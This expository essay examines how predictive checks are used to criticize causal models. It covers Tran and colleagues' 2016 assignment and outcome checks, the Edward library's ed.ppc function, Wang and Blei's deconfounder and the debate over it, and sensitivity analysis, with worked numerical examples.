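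The classes come in pairs from the same school and grade, one treated and one not. Tran and colleagues needed no assignment model, because the experimenters had randomized the classes. The most flexible outcome model in the 2016 paper predicts a class's final score from its initial score, a baseline for its pair and, if it was treated, an effect that depends on the grade. The weight on the initial score and the amount of noise also vary by grade. This model passed the outcome check. A version with one effect and one weight on initial scores for all four grades clearly failed, and so did a version with a single baseline for all pairs.

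However, the flexible model had a large advantage because it estimates a separate effect for each grade from the same scores used to check it. Randomization should make the initial scores of treated and untreated classes similar, so each estimated effect will be close to the simple difference in their final scores for that grade. Holding out some of the final scores would have made the test harder.

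The failure of the model with one effect is more informative. Its estimate of the shared effect depends mostly on the grades with the least noisy scores, but the check counts every class equally. Suppose two grades have equal numbers of classes and effects of 8 and 2 points, and the noise has nine times the variance in the grade with the larger effect. The model's estimate would be about (8 + 9 × 2)/10 = 2.6, but the average effect is 5. A gap like that could make the model fail, and letting the effect vary by grade, as the flexible model does, would fix it. The failure of the model with a single baseline is harder to interpret because Tran and colleagues do not say whether the single baseline distorted the effects or only the spread.

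In this experiment, researchers can still estimate the average effect if the outcome model fails the check, because randomization makes the weighted difference between treated and untreated classes an unbiased estimate without any outcome model. A pass means that the outcome model matches that estimate to within the spread of its reference distribution. In the cockroach study, the accuracy of the weighted difference depends on the assignment model. If the assignment and outcome models leave out the same confounder, both can give the same wrong estimate, and the outcome model can still pass.

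## Did Edward and later causal inference take up the method?

Edward's built-in function for predictive checks can run the assignment check but not the outcome check as the 2016 paper defines it. The paper's influence on later causal inference is clearest in Blei's own work with Yixin Wang on the deconfounder, a method that makes checking the assignment model part of estimating the effects.

### Box's loop as software

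Tran, Blei and four colleagues posted their paper on the Edward library on 31 October 2016, the same month as the causal paper. In the revised version, Tran, Kucukelbir and colleagues (2017) explain that the library is named after George Edward Pelham Box and that its parts follow Box's loop.

In the modelling step, the user defines random variables that depend on one another. One example uses two lines of code to define an unknown probability with a uniform prior and 50 yes-or-no observations drawn with that probability. The same code could also serve as the assignment model for 50 severely ill patients.

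In the inference step, Edward approximates the posterior. It can draw samples, as Stan does, but its developers concentrated on variational inference, which searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior. They wanted to fit complex models to massive data sets quickly. A poor approximation can make a good model fail a check, so the inference may be the cause of a failure, not the model. Edward's home page, *A library for probabilistic modeling, inference, and criticism*, accordingly lists criticism of both the model and the inference.

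The two main functions in Edward's criticism step are ed.evaluate, which computes a score such as classification error or mean squared error, and ed.ppc, which runs a posterior predictive check. The documentation page *Model Criticism* treats the first as a special case of the second, with a realized value but no reference distribution.

A regression example in the Edward paper shows why the reference distribution matters, although Edward's developers do not point this out. They simulated 500 data points with a noise variance of 0.01 but fitted a model that fixes the variance at 1. On test data, ed.evaluate gives a mean squared error of 0.012, which they call low. If they had used mean squared error as the discrepancy in a predictive check, the reference distribution would have centred near 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the model would have failed badly. The discrepancy in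 their own check was the largest outcome, which depends mostly on the regression line, so the check would probably miss that the model's noise variance is too high.

### Which of the two checks fits?

The Edward paper and the causal paper explain in nearly the same words why models need criticism. Nobody can show that a model is true, but one can find where it goes wrong, and criticism "helps justify the model as an approximation or point to good directions" for revision. But Tran and colleagues don't mention Edward or Box's loop in the causal paper, and they fitted their models in Stan. Tran and Blei worked on both papers, so the shared wording isn't evidence that one project grew out of the other.

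According to the reference page for Edward's *ed.ppc*, the user supplies a discrepancy T, the data x and, if T needs them, the posterior for the hidden quantities z. Edward simulates 100 data sets by default and returns two lists of values:

$$\big(T(x^{\text{rep},1},z^1),\,T(x^{\text{rep},2},z^2),\,\ldots\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\big(T(x,z^1),\,T(x,z^2),\,\ldots\big)$$

The first list is the reference distribution and the second is the realized discrepancy. This is Algorithm 1 when x is the treatments and z is the assignment parameters φ.

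Algorithm 2 does not fit ed.ppc because it uses different formulas for simulated and real data, while ed.ppc applies the same function T to both. A user could still program Algorithm 2 by hand.

The restriction would have helped here. To use ed.ppc, an analyst could simulate treatments along with outcomes and make T the weighted formula, which needs only the treatments and recorded outcomes. The simulated data would then have the same noise from weighting as the real data. In the earlier example where a correct model failed about three quarters of the time, both variances would be 85, instead of 2 and 85.

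### Causal models in Edward

In a thread on Edward's forum titled *The Book of Why*, after a book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a user called rrtucci asked for future versions of Edward to include Pearl's interventions, in which one sets a variable to a chosen value and works out the consequences. Tran replied, "Any generative model is a causal model", and concluded that Edward already supported causality.

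The argument is that one can rewrite any simulation as a set of structural equations, which compute each variable from its causes and random noise. To simulate treatment for a severely ill patient in the hospital, one draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and gives the drug if the number is below 0.8. To intervene, one replaces that equation with "give the drug".

However, a model can have this form and still be wrong about causes. Suppose a model of the hospital leaves out severity. In it, half of the patients get the drug, and 58% of the treated and 62% of the untreated recover. These rates match the hospital's overall records exactly, so the model would pass any predictive check that uses only treatments and recoveries. But in this model, giving patients the drug lowers their recovery rate by 4 points, when the drug actually raises it by 20. Tran allows for this in the reply, adding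 that causality is "really about guaranteeing the right assumptions about your data".

Tran also mentioned that he and Blei had used Edward for causal models of genome-wide association studies, which look for genetic variants that affect a trait. This shows that Edward was used for causal inference, but not that anyone used it for the 2016 paper's checks.

When Grisaitis asked in *Status of Edward given Edward2 / TensorFlow Probability* whether anyone still maintained Edward, Tran, posting as dustin (2018), answered "Unfortunately no". PyPI, the public index of Python packages, still lists version 1.3.5 as the latest release, and its only ready-built file is for Python 2. The code remains online, and in May 2025 Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, showed 220 open issues and a last update in March 2024.

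Edward's successor is Google's *Edward2*, which its developers describe as "a passion project maintained by part-timers". Its introductory guide explains how to write models and manipulate their computations, but includes no counterpart to ed.ppc. One example computes a model's accuracy in a few lines of ordinary code, and a user could write a predictive check the same way.

### Who cites the paper?

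The causal paper circulated as a preprint and appears never to have been published in a journal or conference proceedings. *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2019) still cited it as a preprint two and a half years later, and is the one work that clearly draws on it, though there may well be others.

They cite the 2016 paper twice. The first citation lists it among several bodies of work related to their check of the assignment model, including earlier research on held-out data and on checking hierarchical models stage by stage. Their check and the 2016 paper's both use the log-probability of the assignments, but they cite so much related work that the resemblance doesn't show where the idea came from.

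The second citation supports the statement that one can check an outcome model by how well it predicts held-out observed outcomes. This check is easier than the 2016 outcome check but less informative about effects. In the hospital example, the model without severity would correctly predict the recovery rates of new treated and untreated patients, as long as the doctors kept prescribing the same way. The weighted check would reveal the model's error, because the weights recover an effect of +20 points while the model predicts −4.

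### The deconfounder

Wang and Blei start with a film producer who wants to know how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre is a confounder because it affects both who is in the cast and how much the film earns. Suppose the data do not record genre. With a single actor to study, the producer would be stuck. But the data cover many actors, and genre leaves a pattern in the casts, since action stars tend to appear together. The deconfounder uses that pattern in three steps:

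1. Fit a factor model to the causes, here the actors in each film. A factor model gives each film a few hidden variables and assumes that, given these, the causes are independent of one another.
2. Estimate the hidden variables for each film. These are the "substitute confounder".
3. Estimate the effects of the causes on the outcome, adjusting for the substitute as if it were an ordinary covariate.

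The method still assumes that the data include every confounder that affects only one cause. When a study has only one cause, this assumption is the same as unconfoundedness.

The first step requires a good factor model, so Wang and Blei include a predictive check. For each film, they hide some randomly chosen entries of the cast list, fit the model to the rest and simulate the hidden entries. The discrepancy t is the expected log-probability of the hidden entries, and the predictive score is

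$$\text{score}=P\big(t(\mathbf{a}^{\text{rep}}_{\text{held}})<t(\mathbf{a}_{\text{held}})\big)$$

The ideal score is about 0.5. A score near 0 means the real entries are much less probable under the model than the simulated ones. Wang and Blei accept any model that scores above 0.1 and call this threshold "a subjective design choice".

A one-sided threshold misses models that are too vague. In the hospital example, a model might give severe patients a 0.6 chance of the drug and mild patients 0.4, when the right figures are 0.8 and 0.2. The average log-likelihood of the real treatments would be −0.59. The simulated treatments would average −0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.014. The real treatments fit the model much better than its own simulations do, so the score would be almost 1 and the model would pass.

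Wang and Blei tested whether the score predicts accurate causal estimates, using simulated traits and genetic data. The table shows their results for data based on the 1000 Genomes Project, with strong effects relative to the noise. Errors are root mean squared, in hundredths.

| Adjustment | Predictive score | Error, numerical trait | Error, yes-or-no trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.8 | 38.2 |
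| Gaussian mixture | 0.02 | 67.2 | 35.4 |
| Probabilistic principal components | 0.15 | 66.0 | 36.1 |
| Poisson factorization | 0.17 | 64.3 | 34.8 |
| Logistic factor analysis | 0.17 | 64.0 | 37.1 |
| Deep exponential family | 0.20 | 63.7 | 33.7 |
| True confounders | – | 60.3 | 32.8 |

For the numerical trait, the one model that failed the check had the largest error of the five, and the model with the highest score had the smallest. Wang and Blei conclude that the check is a good indication of when the deconfounder fails. The check was less reliable for the yes-or-no trait, where two models that passed had larger errors than the one that failed. For the numerical trait, even the best model removed only about 60% of the extra error from not adjusting for the confounders.

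### Does a good fit identify the effect?

Tran and colleagues assumed unconfoundedness and did not check it. The deconfounder uses a model's good fit to the causes as part of the argument for unconfoundedness, so the check has to support a much stronger claim.

Imai and Jiang (2019) object in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* that several factor models may be compatible with the same distribution of causes. Citing a result by Alexander D'Amour, they add that even a unique factor model does not generally identify the effects.

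A linear example makes the difficulty plain. Wang and Blei's theory requires that the causes determine the substitute exactly, which is plausible when there are many causes and few hidden variables. Let the substitute be z = Σα<sub>j</sub>a<sub>j</sub>, and let the outcome depend on the causes with effects β<sub>j</sub> and on the substitute with weight γ. Then the expected outcome is

$$\sum_j \beta_j a_j+\gamma z=\sum_j(\beta_j+\gamma\alpha_j)\,a_j$$

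The data determine only the sums β<sub>j</sub> + γα<sub>j</sub>. If α<sub>j</sub> = 1 and the sum is 3, the effect β<sub>j</sub> could be 3 with no confounding (γ = 0), or 1 with γ = 2. The factor model doesn't use outcomes, so it fits equally well in both cases, and no check of its fit could distinguish them.

Wang and Blei avoid this by making further assumptions. One of their theorems requires the substitute to change only in jumps as the causes change, while the causes and the confounder each affect the outcome smoothly. Another covers only comparisons that leave the substitute the same. Under that theorem, one could ask what a James Bond film would have earned with the cast of the Bourne films, which are also spy films, but not with the cast of *The Shawshank Redemption*. Wang and Blei argue that D'Amour's result does not contradict these theorems, because it concerns a different causal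 quantity and does not make the same assumptions.

Elizabeth Ogburn, Ilya Shpitser and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen went further and alleged "foundational errors". Wang and Blei rejected the charge in a reply, also from 2019. They did grant that the method reduces confounding bias but increases variance, and that it should not be used on causes that affect one another, as in a time series. They also called for "rigorous methods of model criticism" to assess the substitute confounder.

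Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020) then gave examples in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*. In one, two causes are independent and the substitute is an unrelated coin flip. The causes are independent given the coin flip, as a factor model requires, but adjusting for it cannot remove any confounding. Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, answer that the causes do not determine the coin flip, so the example violates an assumption of the theory. They concede in a footnote that another example satisfies their original assumption about single-cause confounders. But it violates a refined version that Imai and Jiang had suggested, and its causes do not determine the substitute either.

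By then the two sides agreed on more than their language suggests. Ogburn and her colleagues had objected that a substitute determined by the causes makes the confounder effectively observed. Wang and Blei accepted this and regard it as the basis of the method. But a score above 0.1 does not show whether real confounders can be fully recovered from the causes. Wang and Blei describe the deconfounder as "not a turnkey solution to causal inference" and still advise researchers to measure confounders.

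### Other ways to check a causal analysis

*Prior and posterior checking of implicit causal assumptions* (Linero, 2023) addresses the problem mentioned earlier of priors that all but rule out confounding. Suppose treatment depends on one weighted sum of p unrelated covariates and the outcome depends on another weighted sum of the same covariates. Confounding requires the two sums to be correlated. If the weights have independent normal priors centred on zero, with the same spread for every covariate, the correlation has a prior mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√p, which is only 0.01 with 10,000 covariates.

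The 2016 assignment check cannot reveal this problem because it uses only one of the two sums. The outcome check might detect the resulting bias once the model is fitted. Simulating from the priors and computing the correlation would reveal the problem earlier.

The statisticians Peng Ding and Tianyu Guo use posterior predictive p-values to test whether a treatment has any effect. If the drug made no difference to anyone, each patient's two potential outcomes would be equal, so the records would contain both and no imputation or weighting for missing outcomes would be necessary. In the hospital example, this would mean that the 46 severe and 74 mild patients who recovered would have done so with or without the drug. An analyst can keep those recoveries fixed, simulate new treatments from the assignment model, and compute the gap in recovery rates between treated and untreated patients, averaged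 over the two severity groups. The simulated gaps centre on zero with a standard deviation of about 8 points, so the real gap of 20 points is strong evidence of some effect. The same formula applies to real and simulated data, so this test would work with ed.ppc. It needs no outcome model, so it cannot show whether an outcome model is any good.

All of these methods leave some assumptions untested. The usual tool for those assumptions is sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the conclusion changes if an assumption is wrong by a given amount. Wang and Blei recommend it when a study may have missed a single-cause confounder.

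In the hospital, suppose the doctors favoured robust patients, so that within each severity group the treated patients would have had a recovery rate δ higher than the untreated ones if both had received the same care. Among severe patients, the average effect is then

$$\underbrace{0.8(0.5)+0.2(0.5-\delta)}_{\text{all take the drug}}-\underbrace{\big[0.8(0.3+\delta)+0.2(0.3)\big]}_{\text{none take it}}=0.2-\delta$$

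The same calculation for mild patients also gives 0.2 − δ. A hidden difference of 10 percentage points would halve the estimated benefit, and one of 20 would eliminate it. The hospital's records look the same for every δ, so the analyst has to use knowledge of the doctors and patients to judge how large a difference is believable.
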